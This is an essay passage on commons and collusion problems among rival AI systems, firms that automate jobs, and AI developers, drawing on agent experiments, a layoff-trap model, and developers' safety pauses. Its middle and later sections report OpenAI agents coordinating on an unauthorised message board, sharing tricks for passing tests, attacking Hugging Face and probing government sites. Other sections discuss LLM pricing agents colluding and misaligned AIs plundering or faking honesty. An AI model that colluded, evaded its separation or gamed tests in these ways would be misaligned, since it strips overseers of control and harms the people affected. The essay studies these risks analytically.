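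These players could see how many others had cooperated but not which ones, so they couldn't punish a particular cheater. This made cooperation harder than in a cartel with good monitoring, though perhaps no harder than in one whose members steal in secret.

*OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent test to mix agents from different developers. Five agents pick apples in an orchard where apples grow back only if others remain nearby, and grow back faster the more there are. The agents can't talk to each other. They play five trials of up to 400 steps on the same map and carry notes from each trial to the next.

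All eight models the researchers tested stripped the orchard before the end of every trial when they played in teams made up of a single model. Claude Opus 5.5's teams made it last much longer than the others because they worked out that they should wait for apples to regrow. Their orchards lasted longest in the second trial but died sooner in later trials, as the agents decided that their teammates would take any apples they left.

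When Claude Opus 5.5 instead played with one model each from OpenAI, DeepSeek and the developers of GLM and Qwen, the mixed team stripped the orchard about as fast as the worse teams had. Claude wrote in its notes that "Apples held back mostly go to others". The users in the fish war save so little for the same reason.

The mixed team did well in a second game, where apples grew only if somebody kept a river clean. Claude went on cleaning while the DeepSeek and Qwen agents almost stopped. The team collected more apples than any single-model team except Claude's own, but Claude earned far less than it had among copies of itself. One agent can clean a river for everyone even if it can't make four others leave apples on the trees. Similarly, a single AI might keep the power grid running for its rivals but be unable to stop them from plundering the companies that use it.

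Guo and colleagues sampled only three maps for each game, so the exact ranking of the models may not mean much. The finding that restraint fails when only one agent practices it is more believable, because theory predicts it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about agents that manage real resources, such as water in a reservoir. An agent that respects a limit on use loses out to those that don't, so shared rules have to enforce the limit. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) treats overuse as a failure of coordination among four agents that share an energy reserve. The agents don't know how much they can safely draw, and AIs living off an economy probably wouldn't either.

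None of this shows what rival AIs would do if they could negotiate. GovSim's agents could talk but all ran the same model, while the orchard experiment used models from different developers but didn't let them communicate. A test would be much closer to a real cartel if models from different developers could negotiate, monitor each other and punish those that broke an agreement.

### What price-fixing suggests

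The best evidence that AI agents can jointly restrain themselves comes from markets. The toy model is mathematically the same as a standard model of competing companies that each decide how much to sell. A company that sells less keeps the price up for all of them, just as an AI that takes less keeps output up. Collusion between companies hurts customers, whereas people would gain if several AIs agreed to take less, but the companies and the AIs have the same incentive to break their agreement.

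*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which language models set prices above the competitive level on their own. In another experiment, agents selling several products divided the markets between them. The pricing experiments, by Fish and colleagues, tested whether models would charge these higher prices without instructions to collude (*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, 2026).

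*Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) put cheap versions of Gemini, Claude, GPT and DeepSeek into a market with four sellers, and found that mixing models from different developers did not in itself reduce collusion. The more strongly a model tended to raise prices, the less it gained. DeepSeek gained the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT.

Differences in patience do more harm to collusion. According to *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), less patient agents have more to gain from undercutting the others, which makes high prices harder to sustain. Misaligned AIs with different retirement dates would have this problem even if they cared equally about the future.

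One likely reason agents hold back in markets but not in orchards is that sellers can see each other's prices and respond to a cut straight away. The orchard agents saw only what was near them, and once an apple was eaten, it was gone. If this is right, AIs would find it easier to agree on openly collected taxes than on how much each could steal in secret.

### Copies may not need a cartel

Copies of one AI might limit what they take without any threat of punishment. If a copy knows that the others think exactly as it does, it may reason that if it cheats, they will all cheat and all be worse off. This reasoning is controversial, because one copy's choice doesn't cause the others to make the same choice.

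Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, turn the idea into a formula. Let *b* be the chance, as each AI sees it, that another AI would make the same change of plan as it does. In the toy model, their definition implies that *n* AIs together take *n*/(*n* + 1 + (*n* − 1)*b*) of output. For five AIs, this gives:

| Similarity (*b*) | Total take | What people keep |
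|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83% | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 62.5% | 0.14 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.25 |

Even moderate similarity between the AIs removes most of the excess taking. The discount factor doesn't appear in the formula, so AIs that reasoned this way would hold back even if they expected to be gone tomorrow.

Some current models do reason like this, at least in pairs. Kundu and colleagues gave nine models a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. When the instructions didn't mention similarity, the eight newer models betrayed the other player essentially every time. When told how similar the other player was, six of the nine switched to full cooperation between 60% and 80% similarity. GPT-5.4 mini always betrayed, and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% similarity but never at 100%.

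Cooperation became much harder with more than two players. Gemini and Claude also responded even to similarity scores that were random noise, so a greedy AI could fool such rivals by pretending to be more like them than it was.

The Hugging Face incident involved cooperation on a far larger scale. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, sent investigators to OpenAI. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes agents coordinating for days on an unauthorised message board. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) says that roughly 700 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, pursued goals that none could have achieved alone. Some accepted failure on their own task to help the group, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026).

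All of these agents came from one developer, so the incident is weak evidence about how rivals would behave. They also had similar tests to pass and nothing to divide among themselves. An agent gives up little by sharing a trick for passing a test, whereas a thief who leaves money for others gives up that money. The details are also somewhat uncertain, because the investigators relied heavily on an OpenAI model that had taken part in the hacks to sift through the records.

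Still, agents from the same developer may cooperate much better with each other than with other agents. If so, seven hundred agents from one company might behave like one taker, and the number of separate takers people face would be closer to the number of developers than to the number of agents. But five copies of the same model stripped the orchard every time, which is a reason not to assume such cooperation.

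### Will more capable AIs bargain better?

Trivedi and colleagues expect capable AIs to cooperate badly if developers keep training them as they do now. Developers mostly train and test an AI against a world that doesn't respond to it, but once the AI is in use, people, institutions and other AIs change their behaviour in response. The harder the AI exploits a pattern in their behaviour, the more reason they have to change and the sooner the pattern disappears. A more capable AI exploits patterns more thoroughly, so extra capability could make the problem worse.

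In the toy model, the same AIs could settle into a cartel, open taking or complete looting, and each outcome can sustain itself. An AI that has only learned to predict the others may do well in whichever outcome it finds itself in but never help the group move to a better one. Prediction is also hard because the others may change their plans when they learn what the AI expects of them.

Trivedi and colleagues don't think competition will make AI systems cooperate. It can favour cooperation when the same identifiable partners meet repeatedly and cheats lose their reputation or face punishment, provided this all happens before too much damage is done. But AI systems often deal with each other anonymously or through intermediaries, and their developers can retrain or rename them, so an AI might escape a bad reputation.

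One reason to expect rival AIs to reach good bargains is that they would lose a lot without them. AIs clever enough to run an economy would notice this and have good reason to seek an agreement. An AI whose training had left it bad at cooperating could design a better negotiator, or rewrite itself to keep its promises if it thought others might do the same. Several AIs could also build a joint successor that pursued a mixture of their goals, and hand everything over to it.

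There is experimental evidence for both sides. Larger models did better in GovSim, and agents that were good at forming beliefs about each other made the resource last longer. Kundu and colleagues also cite tests by Anthropic in which more capable models looked more favourably on the kind of reasoning that lets copies cooperate. But Claude Opus 5.5 understood that waiting in the orchard would lead to a better outcome, and it still had no way to bring that outcome about among other models.

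Commitment therefore seems to be the larger obstacle. A capable AI can probably work out what a good agreement would look like, but it won't act on one unless it believes the others will keep their side. A cleverer rival may be better at proving it is honest, but also at faking the proof. The AIs would also have to agree on shares, and each would go on taking while they argued. A strong AI might demand most of the take and threaten to loot if it didn't get it, and the others might refuse because they thought it was bluffing.

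If AIs did find a way to make binding agreements, people would gain the most in the period before the AIs became self-sufficient. Two AIs that knew when that would happen could wait until the final year to plunder, as a lone AI would, and then divide what was left, instead of racing to plunder at once.

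## Are AI developers and the firms that use AI already in such a commons?

The argument about rival AIs could apply to any group whose members live off the same output and each bear only a small part of the damage they do to it, whether or not any AI is misaligned. Companies that replace workers with perfectly obedient AI may be such a group, because the people they lay off are also some company's customers.

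*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models this idea. Several identical firms sell to the same customers, and each decides once how many of its jobs to give to AI. A firm keeps everything it saves on wages, but the workers it lays off spend less at all the firms, so each of *N* firms bears only 1/*N* of the sales lost through its own layoffs.

### What does a firm lose by laying off a worker?

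The model has the following parts:

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *w* | Yearly wage for one job | $50,000 |
| *c* | Yearly cost of having AI do the job | $15,000 |
| *s* = *w* − *c* | What the firm saves by automating the job | $35,000 |
| *η* | Share of lost wages that new jobs or benefits replace | 30% |
| *λ* | Share of workers' income that they spend at these firms | 50% |
| *ℓ* = *λ*(1 − *η*)*w* | Sales that all the firms together lose per automated job | $17,500 |
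| *k* | How quickly jobs get harder to automate | $50,000 |

The AI cost, *η* and *λ* match those in an illustration by Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, while the $50,000 wage and the value of *k* are made up. Firms automate the easiest jobs first. Once a firm has automated a share *α* of its jobs, fitting AI into the next one costs *k* × *α*. At 35%, for example, this cost is $17,500.

A firm without rivals would stop there. Automating the next job would save it $35,000 in wages but lose it $17,500 in sales, leaving just enough to cover the $17,500 cost of installing the AI. If there are five firms, each loses only $3,500 in sales by automating a job, so it keeps going until the next job costs $31,500 to automate, which happens at 63%.

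In general, each firm automates a share (*s* − *ℓ*/*N*)/*k* of its jobs, while the share that would maximise the firms' joint profit is (*s* − *ℓ*)/*k*. The difference between them is *ℓ*(1 − 1/*N*)/*k*. With the figures above, this gives:

| Number of firms | Jobs automated | Workers' income compared with before | Extra yearly profit per original job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 76% | $3,060 |
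| 2 | 52.5% | 63% | $2,300 |
| 5 | 63% | 56% | $1,100 |
| Very many | 70% | 51% | $0 |

With very many firms, workers lose almost half their income and the firms gain nothing. Falling sales cancel out what each firm saves by cutting costs.

In the toy model of theft, an AI takes less when its rivals take more, but a firm in the layoff model does best by automating the same share whatever the others do. Knowing that its rivals' layoffs will shrink its sales doesn't change this, because keeping its own workers would bring back little of the lost spending.

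Better AI can make this worse. If AI also produces more than the workers it replaces, each firm has an extra reason to automate, because it can take customers from firms that automate less. But when all the firms do this, no firm gains market share.

### Which policies would slow the layoffs?

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas test several policies against this one problem. For five firms, their formulas give:

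| Policy | Jobs automated | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | |
| Tax on profits | 63% | The most profitable choice before tax is still the most profitable after it |
| Basic income paid from general taxes | 63% | It adds the same amount to a firm's sales whether or not the firm automates |
| Giving workers all the profits | 58% | Workers spend only half of the money at these firms |
| Agreement among four of the firms | 42% at those four, 63% at the fifth | The fifth firm benefits without holding back |
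| Tax of $14,000 a year on each automated job | 35% | The firm pays for the sales that the other four lose |

The table measures only how much firms automate. A basic income would still protect people's living standards, and payments that go only to laid-off workers would narrow the gap by replacing more of their lost wages.

Retraining could also narrow the gap between how much firms automate and the joint optimum. If laid-off workers recovered 60% of their wages instead of 30%, five firms would automate 66% of jobs, compared with a joint optimum of 50%. The firms would automate slightly more than they would at 30%, but less of that automation would be wasteful.

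The automation tax is the only policy in the table that reaches the joint optimum, but it would be hard to run. The government would have to work out which jobs AI had replaced, and firms might move the work abroad. Bayraktar (2026), in *The Demand Externality of Automation*, points out that the tax raises money only from the automation that remains, and that a full assessment has to account for administrative losses and who gets the revenue.

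### Could firms agree to keep more workers?

The model rules out lasting agreements partly because each firm chooses only once. If firms chose every year and could see each other's choices, they could punish cheating as the cartel of AIs did. A firm that cheated would gain as much in the first year as it lost in each later year, so a discount factor of 0.5 would be enough to keep it in the agreement, however many firms there were.

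Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas expect agreements to fail anyway, because firms can't easily see how much their rivals have automated, and a firm that has paid to automate a job is unlikely to reverse it. The first reason is a serious obstacle, especially in an industry with thousands of firms. The second is less convincing, since the other firms could still punish the cheat by automating too. Competition authorities might also object if firms agreed on how many people to employ.

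A merger would avoid the need for an agreement, but it helps much less than the table suggests if workers spend their money across many industries. If laid-off workers would have spent 5% of their unreplaced wages on cars, a car maker with no competitors loses $1,750 in sales for each job it automates, and other industries lose the rest. A company would have Olson's encompassing interest only if it sold people a large part of everything they buy.

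### Does the lost spending really disappear?

Firms that automate in this model still produce as much as before. Lower spending reduces prices, so anyone who still has money can buy the same goods for less. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas count lost profits and wages but leave out this gain to buyers. The damage to living standards could therefore be smaller than the figures in the table, although lower prices don't much help people who have lost their income.

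Automation also shifts income from workers to owners, who save more of it. If interest rates can fall freely, other people will borrow those savings and invest or spend them, and total spending will recover. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that an automation tax would then have nothing to correct. But they argue that this adjustment fails when rates are already close to zero, and that it doesn't help laid-off workers who can't borrow against their future income.

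In Fornaro and Wolf (2026), *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, automation can reduce total output when the government and the central bank don't respond. Each firm automates to cut its costs and ignores the effect on other firms' sales. As workers' share of income drops, consumption falls, and firms that expect poor sales invest less. If the central bank instead keeps the economy at full employment, the same technology produces a boom, and workers eventually consume more than before because total output has grown by more than their share has shrunk.

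The central bank might struggle to do this. Automation reduces the demand for labour, so real wages have to fall at first to keep everyone employed. Employers rarely cut wages in money terms, so prices have to rise instead. Later, weak consumption may require interest rates below zero. Fornaro and Wolf suggest subsidising employment or cutting taxes on labour, which would lower firms' costs and support workers' incomes. They don't claim that a slump is the most likely result.

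Bayraktar's model also allows either outcome. Firms are likely to automate too much if the people who lose wages have few savings and spend most of what they earn, and if a small group owns the firms. So the case for a layoff trap depends heavily on who loses work and who owns the firms, as well as on how many firms compete.

Firms could also automate too little. If laid-off workers moved into better-paid jobs, for example building data centres, each layoff would eventually raise spending, and the firm that laid them off would get only a fraction of the benefit. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think this is unlikely for now, because in the past workers who lost their jobs usually suffered large and lasting falls in income.

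### Has AI started to shrink workers' incomes?

There is no sign yet of layoffs large enough to trigger this trap. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed the payroll records of 3.5 to 5 million American workers up to June 2026. Employment at the firms they studied had grown by about 6% since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and by about 4% even in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

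Young workers have done worse. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs was 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with the rest. Older workers had no comparable gap. Most of the decline came from companies hiring fewer young people rather than from more of them leaving or losing their jobs. It was concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to automate tasks.

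AI may not have caused all of this. The gap shrinks when Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for how much education each occupation requires, and it is smaller in national surveys. Some of the differences between occupations also began before ChatGPT. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, mentions rising interest rates, over-hiring during the pandemic and remote work as other possible causes. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap remained after they accounted for interest rates and remote work, and it was still widening in mid-2026, long after rates had peaked.

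Even if AI caused the whole gap, it would be weak evidence for the layoff trap. People in their early twenties are a small part of the workforce and earn less than older workers, so the loss of their wages reduces total spending only slightly. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say the clearest evidence for their model would be falling profits during mass layoffs, and that displacement hasn't reached the necessary scale. American employers announced more than a million job cuts in 2025 and cited AI for only about 55,000 of them.

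The decline in hiring might do more damage through lost experience. Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia (2026), in *Immiserizing Automation*, model careers in which junior jobs lead to more productive senior ones. Automating the junior work lowers people's early earnings and makes them wait longer for the rewards. Fewer people then choose such careers, and the supply of experienced workers falls. If the automation saves little money, long-run output ends up lower than before.

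Asriyan and colleagues find that the change is Pareto efficient, meaning nobody could gain from a different outcome without somebody else losing. Although it looks like a commons, with each company hoping that another will train the next generation, future output can fall without the kind of waste that makes everyone in a commons poorer. The payroll data don't show whether companies are also holding back from training people whom rivals might later hire.

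### Is AI using up public knowledge?

AI developers trained their models on text that people had shared for free, including millions of questions and answers about programming on the website Stack Overflow. When a programmer asks a chatbot instead, the answer is usually private, so other programmers and other AI developers can't find it.

Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, estimated how much activity Stack Overflow lost for this reason. They compared Stack Overflow with Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less useful at the time. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by 25% relative to the other sites.

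Experienced users cut back on posting about as much as new ones, and the ratings of the remaining posts didn't change significantly. If chatbots had removed only the worst posts, the average rating should have gone up. This suggests that the missing posts weren't mostly beginners' questions that somebody had already answered, which would have been a smaller loss.

Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024), in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, also found a decline at Stack Overflow, particularly on topics that ChatGPT handled well, but none in the Reddit communities they studied. They suggest that social ties protected Reddit. People who come partly for the company still have a reason to visit when a chatbot can answer their questions.

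Public knowledge differs from a pasture because developers can copy the whole archive of old answers without leaving less for anyone else. But they may deplete the supply of new answers, because people have less reason to write them when fewer people visit the archive.

Suppose ten developers would each gain $1 from training on a public answer. If one developer's chatbot replaces that answer with a private one, that developer loses $1 and its rivals lose $9 between them. The developer also keeps a record of the conversation, which it may be able to train on and its rivals can't see. The record resembles the private hoards in Lane and Tornell's model, since each developer gains by moving something valuable from the shared stock into its own.

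A single developer would bear the whole $10 loss, but it probably wouldn't send users to a forum, because it sells answers to their questions. It would be more likely to pay people to keep writing, just as Olson's stationary bandit pays for a levee. Stack Overflow took a step in this direction in 2024, when it agreed to sell Google and OpenAI access to its data. If a site can charge for access, its knowledge is no longer a commons that any developer can use for free.

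Developers may also need public answers less than they used to, because they can pay experts to write new ones or train models on programs that a computer can run and check. That would protect the models from the decline of public forums but give developers less reason to save the forums for everyone else.

### How large is one developer's stake in the world?

An AI developer earns a tiny share of a very large economy. Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) gives Anthropic's annualised revenue at the end of July 2026. Axios' *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026) gives a slightly higher figure for OpenAI two months later. Both figures come from unnamed sources. World output is roughly $120 trillion a year, so each company's revenue is about one dollar in every 1,800.

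By Olson's reciprocal rule, a purely selfish company with that share would keep taking revenue until each extra dollar cost the world about $1,800. Even the American lobbies Olson described had a much larger stake in their own country's output.

A developer's current revenue may understate its stake in the wider economy. If it expects to collect 5% of world output one day, it has a reason to protect that output now. Its investors may also own shares in thousands of other companies, and a pension fund that owned a little of everything would lose money if the developer damaged the rest of its investments. But the managers who decide whether to release a model usually have most of their money in the developer itself.

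The small share matters most for risks that would hurt everyone. Suppose a developer is worth $1 trillion and could gain $10 billion by releasing a model early. If a disaster would wipe out the company, the developer breaks even at a 1% chance of disaster. If the same disaster also cost the world a year's output, a 1% chance of it would mean an expected loss of $1.2 trillion, or 120 times the developer's gain. Olson's rule covers only the money, and the people who run the company also live in the world and may care about it for other reasons.

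### Does rivalry make developers less willing to stop?

A developer that pauses alone gives up revenue and may fall behind, while its rivals keep taking the same risks. If five developers contribute equally to a danger, one of them can remove only a fifth of it by stopping. Stopping might even increase the danger if that developer was more careful than the company that replaces it as the leader.

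Anthropic's policy now reflects this problem. The company had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it dropped that promise in February 2026 and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A company with a long lead loses less by pausing, because it can stop for a few months and still be first. But at most one company can have a long lead at a time, and if all of them adopted the same rule while they were closely matched, none would pause.

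Seven months later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for developers to slow down together. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed and promised to do the same. According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need to slow down, though he pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models.

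It makes sense that Anthropic started with evaluators. They cost a company much less than a slowdown, and they could later provide the monitoring that an agreement to slow down would need. Cheating would also be easier to spot among the few leading developers than among thousands of firms quietly replacing staff.

The agreement that followed was much weaker than a joint slowdown. At the end of September, President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit's *‘Robust Internal Control’* (2026) describes it as voluntary and legally unenforceable.

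Yet competition hasn't stopped developers from pausing. OpenAI has done so twice, though its rivals had made no promise to wait. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, it suspended part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports. It paused training again in September, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026).

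These pauses are evidence against the idea that rivalry removes all restraint. But they followed incidents that anyone could trace to OpenAI and that exposed it to lawsuits and angry customers. A developer bears a much larger share of the harm from such an incident than from a slow loss of jobs or a small increase in the chance of a worldwide disaster. Rivalry probably weakens restraint most when the harm falls on everyone and nobody can tell which company caused it.

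### What if the powerful stop needing people?

Merging all the firms in the layoff model would help because the merged firm would still need customers. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) worry about what happens once the people in charge no longer need anyone else. They compare AI with oil. A ruler who can pay for his army with oil money has less reason to educate his citizens or listen to them, because he doesn't depend on their work or taxes. AI that could do most jobs might put many governments and companies in the same position.

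*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader version of this argument. Economies and governments have served people partly because they needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, people could gradually lose their influence, even if no AI tried to seize power. Money and political influence reinforce each other, so people who had lost one would find it harder to keep the other.

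Competition speeds up the replacement of people. A company that keeps human staff after its rivals have found something cheaper will lose business, and a country that does so may fall behind its neighbours. A company or government with no rivals could move more slowly, but it would have no selfish reason to keep people on once it gained more by replacing them. Removing competition would therefore only delay the problem.

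In the layoff model, competition also stops making a difference if AI becomes cheap and easy enough to use. Suppose AI costs only $2,500 a year per job, and the hardest job costs $25,000 to automate. Automating a job now saves $47,500 before that expense. A firm with no rivals still loses $17,500 in sales for each job it automates, which leaves $30,000, more than enough to automate the hardest job. It lays off everyone, as five competing firms would, and workers are left with the 30% of their old wages that other jobs or benefits replace.

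Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas change their policy advice at this point. An automation tax no longer corrects anything, because even a single owner of all the firms would choose to automate every job. People instead need a share of the profits, which a basic income funded by a tax on profits could provide. Firms would get some of the money back as sales, but they wouldn't pay it voluntarily, because each would bear the full cost of its own payments and recover only a small part.

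If the owners could live entirely off AI, they might not need those sales either, because they could trade among themselves for land, energy and machines. This would be the same problem as a self-sufficient AI with no stake in human output, except that people would be giving the orders. The number of owners would then matter mainly for politics. One owner could be harder to remove or bargain with than several who disagree, so a merger that reduced layoffs today could leave people weaker later.

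Drago and Laine would rather spread control of AI widely and build tools that make people more useful. Oil wealth has turned out badly in many countries, but Norway is a hopeful example. It was already a stable democracy when it found large oil reserves in 1969, and its citizens still benefit from the revenue. By the same logic, people have the best chance of securing a lasting share of what AI produces while companies and governments still depend on their work.
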